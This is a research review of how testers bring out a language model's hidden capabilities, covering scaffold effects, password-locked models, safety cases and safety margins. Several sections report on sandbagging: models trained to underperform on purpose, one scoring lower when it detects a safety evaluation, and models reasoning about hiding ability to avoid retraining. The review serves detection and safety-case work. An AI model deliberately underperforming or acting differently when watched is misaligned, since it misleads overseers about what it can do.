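A model can waste a large budget if the software around it discards what it has worked out. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, scored by how few actions a player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's flagship model in two harnesses (scaffolds). The standard harness is the same for all developers and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compacts long histories.

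Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run. The two runs used different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap in scores remains when the setting is the same.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
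| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already investigated the reason with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

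OpenAI had trained these models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the change mostly removed a handicap. The standard harness is still useful because it tests all developers' models under the same conditions. Comparing scores from the two setups is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

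### Why gains arrive after release

A developer fixes the weights before release, but other people can cheaply keep changing the prompts and software around them. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, which few organisations could pay, whereas anyone with access to the model could write a scaffold for it. Soon after GPT-4's release in March 2023, hobbyists were using AutoGPT, a program that made the model break a goal into subtasks and work through them. By April it was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

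Outside teams also try to raise a released model's performance without the developer's help, using combinations the developer did not test. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with an open-source toolkit, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The higher figure is self-reported and may not cover the same games, so it is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's two runs with Astra.

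Some improvements do depend on the developer. ARC Prize could preserve Astra's hidden reasoning only because OpenAI's programming interface offers that option. A provider can also limit token budgets or refuse to connect certain tools. But as tokens become cheaper, more users will afford the long runs in which a model performs better. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers leave a safety margin when deciding whether to release a model, to allow for enhancements nobody has found yet.

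### Where the gains run out

Once a scaffold lets a model see its history and use the tools it needs, a more elaborate one often adds little. In February 2026, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* compared METR's general scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which each company had built for its own models. Neither product performed significantly better. Giving Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result.

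Much of the difference between scaffolds, or harnesses, may also be chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and repeated some runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest problems, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the test. On the larger set of problems, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons. The exceptions depended on the model. One harness was 8 to 9 points worse with a Qwen model, partly because it did not continue answers that had reached the length limit, yet it led another by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hard problems.

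*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) likewise attributes only 0.3% of the variation in success to the scaffold, compared with 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. The three models were probably close in ability, which would make the model's share small. The scaffold had a clearer effect on token use, with one model needing twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

These results come from software repair, and scaffolds may matter more elsewhere. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points on the harder questions when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. The weakest scaffold also had a different set of web tools, so scaffold structure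 may not explain the whole gap. Still, the most capable Claude model in the test gained more from a better scaffold on these questions than the two smaller ones did, which contradicts the idea that better models always depend less on their scaffolds.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. On ordinary software repair, a complex scaffold mainly makes up for a weak model's mistakes, so it helps less as models improve. One such scaffold beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by 5.5 with a stronger model. On more open-ended tasks, such as writing a whole program, only capable models could reliably use the extra planning and delegation. Compaction could make results worse on these tasks, although it had helped on ARC-AGI-3.

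A scaffold can supply a calculator or a search engine, but the model still has to choose a sensible action and understand the result. On Liu and Han's hard problems, the weakest model solved between 10 and 15 of 45 in every harness, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38. More computing time has similar limits. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one, so many runs did not fail because they stopped too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on The Last Ones despite a budget of up to 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of capability, but they warn that a score can also level off because of time limits or poor context management. The ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted the model's reasoning after each action, and more tokens alone would not have restored it.

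## Can testers find a capability that has been deliberately hidden?

When a model's score stops rising, a tester cannot tell whether the model has reached its limit or the elicitation method has missed something. Natural examples are little help in judging the method, because researchers know of only a few capabilities that ordinary prompting missed, and they learned of those because somebody eventually found the key. To score a method, researchers need a model whose full ability they already know. They therefore take a capable model, deliberately hide one of its skills and measure how much of that skill the method recovers.

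Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models to study whether testers can find a deliberately hidden capability. These models show a skill only when the prompt contains a set password, and otherwise perform like a much weaker model. The team locked models on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code, then tried to unlock them without the password.

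### Building a lock

The mathematics experiment used MATH, a set of 12,500 problems that call for written reasoning. It had four steps.

1. The researchers fine-tuned a DeepSeek maths model with seven billion weights to do well on the problems. This became the strong model.
2. They trained Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, to imitate the strong model's answers. Untrained weak models often made no real attempt at a task. After this training, Pythia-1B wrote solutions, though mostly bad ones.
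3. They trained a fresh copy of the DeepSeek model on answers from both. The copy learned to answer like the strong model when the prompt contained the password and like the weak one when it did not.
4. They tried to bring the skill back without the password, and scored the result on problems that they had kept out of all the training.

With x for a problem and p for the password, the training data in the third step were

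D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(p + x + p, strong answer to x)}

The problems in both halves came from the same pool, so only the password told the model which answer to imitate. The locked model's score with the password is the ceiling for any elicitation method, and its score without the password is the floor. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, express a method's success as the share of this gap that it closes:

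R = (a<sub>method</sub> − a<sub>locked</sub>) / (a<sub>unlocked</sub> − a<sub>locked</sub>)

If a model scores 10% when locked and 50% with the password, a method that raises the locked score to 40% has recovered three quarters of the hidden skill.

### Fine-tuning on correct answers

Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations, using GPT-4's solutions for mathematics. On tasks with long answers, including MATH, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, needed a few hundred, probably because a written solution gives the model much more information about the desired behaviour than a single letter does.

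Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, unlocked the rest of the MATH test. Demonstrations in one subject also unlocked other subjects that the team had locked with different passwords. The researchers suggest that the general difference between right and wrong answers stays more prominent in the model than the difference within a single subject, such as biology. Demonstrations from a subject outside the original lock worked less well.

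Low-quality demonstrations were a bigger obstacle than a small number of demonstrations. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often remained far below their full ability, however many answers they trained on. A tester looking for a skill beyond what people or earlier models can do has no better demonstrations to use. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for some dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and they think this weakens the conclusion Anthropic could draw.

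### When reinforcement learning fails

A tester who cannot write a correct answer may still be able to recognise one, and can then use reinforcement learning. In the team's main method, the locked model attempted 640 problems without the password, the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best attempts, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill on code. It worked much less well on MATH, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which hardly ever solved a problem.

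A model that solves 20% of the problems produces 128 correct attempts in a round, so all 64 training examples are right. A model that solves 1% produces about six, so the other 58 examples are wrong answers picked at random, and the model learns little from them. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning failed completely.

A model could also avoid good answers so consistently that training has none to reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 14 billion weights to underperform in this way on programming and biosecurity tests. One model stayed well below its original level for more than 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Another passed about 65% of test cases on ordinary programming tasks but only 20% when it detected signs of a safety evaluation, and reinforcement learning did not close the gap.

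Fine-tuning on correct examples closed the gap in about 100 steps. The team generated the examples with a Qwen model that has only four billion weights, then filtered them for quality. This is more encouraging than the Llama-7B result, but testers can only filter this way if they can tell which solutions are good. The biosecurity model recovered after ten steps, with better examples. A locked model cannot block this kind of training by never producing the right answer, because the tester supplies it.

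### Harder locks and the ranking of methods

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that leave the weights unchanged. The tests used password-locked models and a kind that is harder to unlock, made by circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is further training that, in these models, pushes the activations away from their usual values whenever the password is missing.

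On multiple-choice questions, prompting could bring out the hidden skill in both kinds of model, but activation steering could not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning brought out the hidden skill in the circuit-broken model. Combining methods seemed to help, but the team recommends fine-tuning wherever a tester can use it.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested Mistral models with both kinds of lock. They tried putting five solved examples in the prompt, prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer for it), and adding random noise to the weights, which can disrupt a lock before it destroys the skill. They also tried fine-tuning, either by updating all the weights or by training a small add-on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without the password.

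| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning, small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

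Fine-tuning beat both kinds of prompting on only one of the four models, the instruction-tuned circuit-broken one. It scored only 34% there, while guessing among four options would score about 25%. This seems to contradict the advice from Hofstätter and colleagues, but Niyigaba and colleagues used few demonstrations and tested on multiple-choice questions, for which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of demonstrations. Fine-tuning is therefore the stronger method only with enough good demonstrations.

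The ranking of the methods also varied by model when Niyigaba and colleagues instructed models to underperform instead of training a lock into them. On MMLU, putting five examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 64% on average. For Mistral-24B, five examples lowered the score from 24% to 16%, and fine-tuning raised it to 68%. A tester who used the results from one of these models to choose a method for the other would have chosen badly.

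The team's own method looks for attention heads, small components that move information between positions in the text, whose connections to related heads weaken when the model underperforms. It then switches these heads off without changing the weights. Combined with five examples, the method raised the score of a 70-billion-weight Llama model instructed to underperform from 20% to 47%. On the trained locks, it improved on prompting alone by at most 1.4 points. Success on a model instructed to underperform may therefore be weak evidence that a method will work on one trained to do so.

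### The tester changes the weights, but an outsider need not

A person with the password gets the locked model's full performance with one prompt. A tester without it often has to retrain the model to find the same skill, which users of a closed model may be unable to do.

A tester who finds a skill through fine-tuning still does not know which prompt, if any, would unlock it. If none would, the result overstates what a user could do by prompting, which is an error on the cautious side. The more dangerous error occurs when fine-tuning misses a skill because the demonstrations were poor or too few, and someone later finds a prompt that unlocks it. An outside evaluator may not have permission to fine-tune at all.

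Tan and colleagues showed that a locked skill can return in full without changes to the model's weights. In three models with seven or eight billion weights, correcting the activations along one direction at a single layer recovered the skill in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. This method failed on circuit-broken models, but restoring the internal traces the password leaves recovered the skill fully in those too. Traces of a wrong password in the same format worked about as well, so many more keys could unlock the skill than the researchers had planted.

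These results prove that keys exist but do not give testers a way to find one. Tan and colleagues needed runs of the model in its unlocked state to know what to restore, and they leave open whether a correction could work without such runs.

### An auditing game

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, by a model or its developer. A developer might do it to avoid costly safeguards, and a model might do it to avoid being retrained. Training could also produce a similar effect by accident, for example if unlearning suppresses a skill without removing it. In each case, tests would make the model look safer than it is.

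A tester who suspects sandbagging has to find the hidden skill and avoid accusing honest models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study run at the UK AI Security Institute with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. The blue team had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 in which it could fine-tune them.

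Both sandbagging models came from Llama-3.3-70B. The red team trained Cedar to imitate a Llama model with eight billion weights on many tasks unless a password was present. Oak underperformed only on computer-security exercises, and its "password" was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

The other three models were decoys. Baobab used too many double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. Under the rules, a sandbagging model had to score at least ten points higher with its password on at least one test, and a decoy could lose no more than five points from its original level. The table shows the blue team's estimate of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

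| Model | Truth | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on security exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules probably led the blue team to exaggerate its percentages, because to win it had to give at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each honest one. The mistakes are still informative, because the red team had planned for most of the blue team's methods.

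Reading the models' answers failed to expose Cedar, which had learned to copy a weaker model and so made errors like those of one. This method also produced false alarms. The blue team expected Yew to be more capable than the small reference model, so they found its ordinary failures suspicious. An automated reviewer flagged Baobab partly because its score of 49.9% on a science test was close to 50%.

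Prompting was no better at separating the two groups. The blue team tried worked examples and 16 other standing instructions, including Bible verses, which should not have helped an honest model. Many prompts raised honest models' scores as much as Cedar's. One prompt raised Oak's score on the security exercises by eight points, which led to the only correct accusation of the first phase.

Probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's activations, did better. The blue team had trained them to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and they gave high readings for Cedar across many tests. But Baobab's double negatives also produced high readings, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them.

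The most effective method was to fine-tune each model on one correct solution from the test being run. This raised Cedar's score above what it got with the password and made the blue team confident that Cedar was sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on Oak with the security exercises. It had trained Oak on solutions from other tests instead, saw no gain on the security exercises, and wrongly cleared the model. After the game, the researchers found that the method would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 points.

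Fine-tuning also raised some honest models' scores. Baobab gained ten points on the science test, so the blue team kept suspecting it. On noughts and crosses, one demonstration gave most models a near-perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. Oak's gain from fine-tuning was misleading too, since its password raised its score by only 13 points. Some of the gain beyond that probably came from new learning or from skills Oak had failed to show but wasn't deliberately hiding.

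Training the models not to refuse harmful requests did not help, although it had worked in earlier research. Adding noise to the weights often raised scores on tasks where a model was sandbagging, but it usually raised scores somewhat on the other tasks too.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. In the short term, they advise fine-tuning models on examples from the actual test, whether or not anyone suspects them of sandbagging. A tester who only wants a high estimate of a model's ability can accept a gain without knowing its cause, but one who wants to know whether the model or its developer is being deceptive needs to know the cause. The evidence is limited to one blue team and ten models across the main game and a practice round.

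### Do planted locks resemble natural hiding?

Greenblatt and colleagues defend their locks as a way to create cases with a known answer. One objection is that fine-tuning may add only a thin layer of behaviour, which more fine-tuning can easily remove. To test this, they built tiny models, with 18 million weights, that had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that acquired the lock later, but the number was still small. On the larger models, replacing the password with a difference in formatting gave similar results.

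Greenblatt and colleagues name other differences between planted locks and natural hiding that they could not remove. A password is a simple rule, while natural hiding may depend on the context in complicated ways. They deliberately trained the strong behaviour into the model, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. The locked models also made weak attempts at the task, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward. All three differences would make planted locks easier to open than natural ones. However, the team made no special effort to resist jailbreaks or block fine-tuning, and some planted backdoors provably resist elicitation.

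A model that sandbags by its own choice might react to the test. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it could perform well whenever it detects training, so that its behaviour isn't changed, and keep underperforming elsewhere. But it would also have to decide when to underperform and by how much. If it reasons about this in writing, a monitor can read the reasoning. Cedar did not have to decide this, because the red team had trained the policy into it. That setup suits a test of dishonest developers better than a test of scheming models.

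Models that only follow an instruction to do badly tend to be clumsier. In the practice round of the auditing game, one sandbagging model trained on examples written under such an instruction sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B favoured certain answer positions when told to underperform, choosing options E and F 58% of the time. A tester could spot this pattern without knowing the model's true ability.

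Success on models that are only instructed to sandbag can also be misleading. The forum post *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning* describes training methods that seemed to stop sandbagging but had only made the model worse at following its standing instructions, including the one to sandbag. The writers wanted to repeat the test on models trained to sandbag, but even weak methods removed the sandbagging from the models they could make.

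*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes how earlier studies produced what they called sandbagging. In one, the researchers told a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. In another, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half the questions right. The model scored lower and wrote that it needed to underperform. Unlike the first model, it worked out for itself that it should do badly, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat.

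More recent work has the same difficulty. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives models harmless data-analysis questions and tells them that high scorers will lose some of their capabilities. A lower score under this threat would show that a model is willing to sandbag, but not that testers can catch one that already does. The models are also told that they must score low to stay deployed, so they don't have to devise that strategy themselves.

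Jang and colleagues varied how much they told current leading models about their training. When they had enough information, some models reasoned explicitly about deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. They did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when the researchers stated it. The models were better at planning to sandbag than at doing it. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not sandbag undetectably without special training, but say they cannot give strong assurances of this.

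## What can a developer claim about a capability its testers did not find?

When testers find no dangerous capability, the developer still has to decide whether that result justifies releasing the model. The developer can set out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a system counts as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer therefore has to give reasons to believe that a capability is absent, which is harder than reporting that nobody found it.

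### The inability argument

For current models, developers mostly rely on the inability argument, which is that the system cannot do the dangerous thing. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares it to explaining that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant, which is true whether or not there are locks or guards. Likewise, the AI system should be too weak to cause a catastrophe even if the developer published its weights and removed every restriction. The argument has six steps.

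1. Testers list the ways in which users, or the system itself, could cause a catastrophe.
2. They design proxy tasks, which are safe tests chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the plans on the list.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after testers fine-tune it to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at these tasks.
5. The system will go on failing during deployment, even if it learns or people modify it.
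6. The testers are about as good as malicious users at thinking of harmful plans.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a developer claims that its system cannot help a technically skilled person without security training carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Each proxy task is to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The danger threshold is the score an apprentice would get.

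The template includes a separate claim that testers brought out the system's full ability. This claim can fail if the testers tried too little or the model was sandbagging. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker. Modest effort may be enough if the attacker is unskilled, but if the attacker is a state, testers should try prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and ideally stop only when no known method would predictably bring a large improvement. Even that may not be enough, because some attackers keep their methods secret and a state may have better training examples, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities.

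Different keys threaten different parts of the argument.

| Kind of key | Claim it can break | How the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | The system fails even after serious elicitation | Testers missed a prompt that would have worked on the day of the test |
| Supplied information | Failing the proxy tasks rules out the real task | Testers make the model answer from memory, but users give it documents |
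| Tools and scaffold | The system will go on failing during deployment | Somebody writes better software after release |
| Computing budget | Both the elicitation claim and the deployment claim | Testers stop a run too early, or computing becomes cheaper |
| Internal activations | The system fails even after serious elicitation | Steering brings out a skill that the testers' methods missed |
| User credentials | None, if testers use an unrestricted version | Testers of the public version mistake a blocked request for inability |

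The deployment claim is especially hard to support because it is a prediction about other people's work. Clymer and colleagues expect testers will usually not find the best scaffold for a given task. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem for companies that build products on another developer's model. The developer may update the model without notice, so the system in use may no longer be the one the company tested.

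For these reasons, a safety case must be kept up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes it as a document that developers maintain until they retire the system. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking the argument after release and to withdraw approval if it fails. Withdrawing approval can protect the public only while the developer controls the weights, because nobody can effectively take a model offline once people have downloaded its weights.

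### Why failures give only a lower bound

A developer can prove that a system has a capability by showing the system use it once under fair conditions. A failure proves much less, since a different prompt might have succeeded. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, therefore describe the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst that the model can do. If P is the set of all prompts, T is the set that testers tried and s(p) is the model's score with prompt p, then

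max<sub>p ∈ T</sub> s(p) ≤ max<sub>p ∈ P</sub> s(p)

More testing can raise the left side, but it cannot show that the two sides are equal unless the score is already at its maximum. Testers cannot try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>100</sup>, strings of 20 tokens. Most of these strings are gibberish, but testers have no complete list of the ones that matter.

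A prompt that fails every time in testing may also succeed on a later attempt. Suppose a model fails a task 300 times in a row. If its true success rate were 1%, it would fail that often with probability 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But if the rate were only slightly below 1%, an attacker making 300 attempts would have almost a 95% chance of at least one success. To protect against an attacker who can make many attempts, testers have to make far more attempts than the attacker or show that the attacker couldn't recognise a success.

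Testers may also have little reason to look for a capability that would stop a release. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the system does badly. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators also read a "risk case", in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. Those experts would have a reason to search for missing keys, though a failed search would still give only a lower bound on what the system can do.

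### Predicting what unseen prompts could do

Che and colleagues tested language models under stronger interventions than an ordinary user could make, much as engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load. They changed the models' activations or weights to see whether the results could predict what untried prompts would bring out.

The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with eleven techniques. Five searched for effective inputs, and six changed the model's activations or weights. A multiple-choice test measured the knowledge. The input techniques stood in for future prompts, which the team could not test directly.

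Tests that change a model's activations or weights can reveal capabilities that prompts miss. The original Llama answered 70% of the questions correctly, and unlearning reduced this to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best input method raised the score only to 28%, so a tester who used prompts alone might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best method that changed activations or weights raised the score to 66%.

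On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much as the best input method. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute then tried a private input method that the rest of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar input could bring out, but the estimate was too low for the other five.

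Gentler changes were better at showing which models were most vulnerable. Altering activations, deleting some weights and training briefly on unrelated text tended to work best on the models where input methods also worked best. The correlations were weaker with the institute's private method, but deleting weights and training on unrelated text remained informative. The team also used four other results to predict each model's worst result under the input methods. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four came from input methods, and 0.83 when the four could include results from changes to activations or weights.

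These predictions probably work because the methods exploit related weaknesses. Three factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the eleven methods worked. But a new prompt could exploit a weakness that none of them do. On the original Llama, before any unlearning, the best input method scored 75%, while the best method that changed activations or weights scored only 71%, so the score from a stronger intervention is not an upper limit on what a prompt can achieve. The fine-tuning also used biology papers, so the models may have relearned some of what they appeared to recover.

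All the models came from one small Llama, and large current models may behave differently. The researchers repeated the experiment with nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat input methods, but there were too few models to establish a reliable correlation. The results support adding such tests to a safety case, including for a closed model, but the tests still give only a lower bound on a model's capability.

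### Safety margins

If testers may have underestimated a model, the developer can require their best score to be well below the level that would be dangerous. The gap is the safety margin. Suppose the danger threshold on a test is T = 50, the best elicited score is S = 30 and an earlier enhancement, such as a new scaffold, added g = 12 points. After n more gains of that size, the margin is

M<sub>n</sub> = T − (S + ng)

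The model's score of 30 is 20 points below the threshold of 50. Another 12-point gain would reduce that margin to 8 points, and a second would raise the score to 54, four points over the threshold. To leave room for two such gains, a developer would have to set its warning level at 50 − 24 = 26, which this model would already have passed.

The result depends mainly on the choice of g. Better prompts and tools added 8 points in METR's agent study, while a larger token budget added 25 in the case AISI gives. A single gain of 25 would take the model in the example over the threshold. Adding gains together is a simplification. Two enhancements that correct the same weakness may add less than the sum of their separate gains, while a new tool and a scaffold that uses it well may add more.

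Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative safety case that defines the margin by time and computing power. The margin allows for a year of expected gains from scaffolds and prompts, and for further training with more than 10% of the computing power used in pre-training. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The developer therefore has to keep measuring the released system with new enhancements, because it can't tell from elapsed time alone when the margin has been exceeded.

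A margin is meaningful only if the test can measure partial progress. If the only test is a complete cyberattack, a model that is one step short and a model that cannot begin both score zero. Clymer and colleagues recommend also testing easier versions and separate parts of the dangerous task, so that developers can see how close a model is to completing the full task.

### What the EU code and company frameworks require

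The European Union has made elicitation part of its rules for the most advanced models. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose final text dates from 10 July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The obligations it covers took effect that August, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

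Developers that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the rule and lists the code's examples of such methods, which include more computing time, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. The effort must match the abilities of likely attackers and the way the developer expects people to use the model. A developer that planned to sell a model as an agent would therefore not meet this requirement if it tested only a plain chat version.

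The code also covers the period after release. Its commitments include monitoring models on the market as part of risk analysis, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), which reproduces them on an unofficial site by one of the code's vice-chairs. Developers must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before release and keep it up to date afterwards. They must also base decisions to release a model, or allow its continued use, on whether its risks are acceptable. A sample company framework that METR (2025) based largely on the code includes "appropriate safety margins", a phrase that leaves their size to the developer's judgement. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (CADE, 2026) reports that, in July 2026, companies and the AI Office were still discussing how to apply the safety chapter.

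Companies' own frameworks are less demanding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper argues that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and that better scaffolds can make new safeguards necessary even when the model is unchanged. The median framework scored 18% overall and 17% on risk analysis and evaluation. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion in that category would have scored only 39%.

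The scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more thoroughly than its framework requires. The Future of Life Institute's review found reports of flexible token limits in cyber tests and of several attempts per question in tests on weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's score of 34%, the highest of the twelve, may also be out of date. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026.

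Vague wording makes these commitments hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for important decisions such as pausing development. California's law SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but it remains unclear what counts as a violation, especially if the framework only promises to re-test "as appropriate".

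### Can developers set margins in a principled way?

Supporters of margins can point to measured gains from past enhancements. Compute-equivalent gain puts these on a common scale. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers use past trends to forecast improvements after release. For a very weak model, the forecast need not be precise. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They still think inability arguments need a large margin, because dangerous improvements from later scaffolds are hard to rule out.

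In a write-up for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, Eli and Joel extended Davidson and colleagues' survey to forecast how fast gains from enhancements grow over time. They call their estimates very rough and many of their assumptions guesswork, and they conclude that the existing data are insufficient. They could not say how well different enhancements combine. They want experiments on tests of dangerous capabilities, because the average gain across ordinary tasks may not predict the gain on dangerous ones well.

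The danger threshold is uncertain too. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical risk limit in their cyber safety case because they think nobody can yet calculate such risks reliably, and a number would suggest more rigour than exists. A 20-point margin below a threshold of 50 means little if the danger might begin at 35. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, so most margins can't be measured against a clear limit.

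These objections are stronger against precise margins than against having a margin at all. A developer could test a proposed rule for setting margins on its older models, by setting each margin from what was known at release and counting how many models later exceeded it through enhancements. If one in five did, reviewers would know roughly how far to trust the rule, though a new kind of enhancement could still exceed the margin. Publishing the weights calls for a larger margin, because the developer cannot withdraw the model if the estimate proves wrong.

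Larger margins cannot make the inability argument work once models are highly capable. Clymer and colleagues think a system able to automate half of cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities that testers look for. Its developer would then have to make a control argument, conceding that the system could cause harm but claiming that safeguards prevent it.

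## How well do the safeguards on released models hold?

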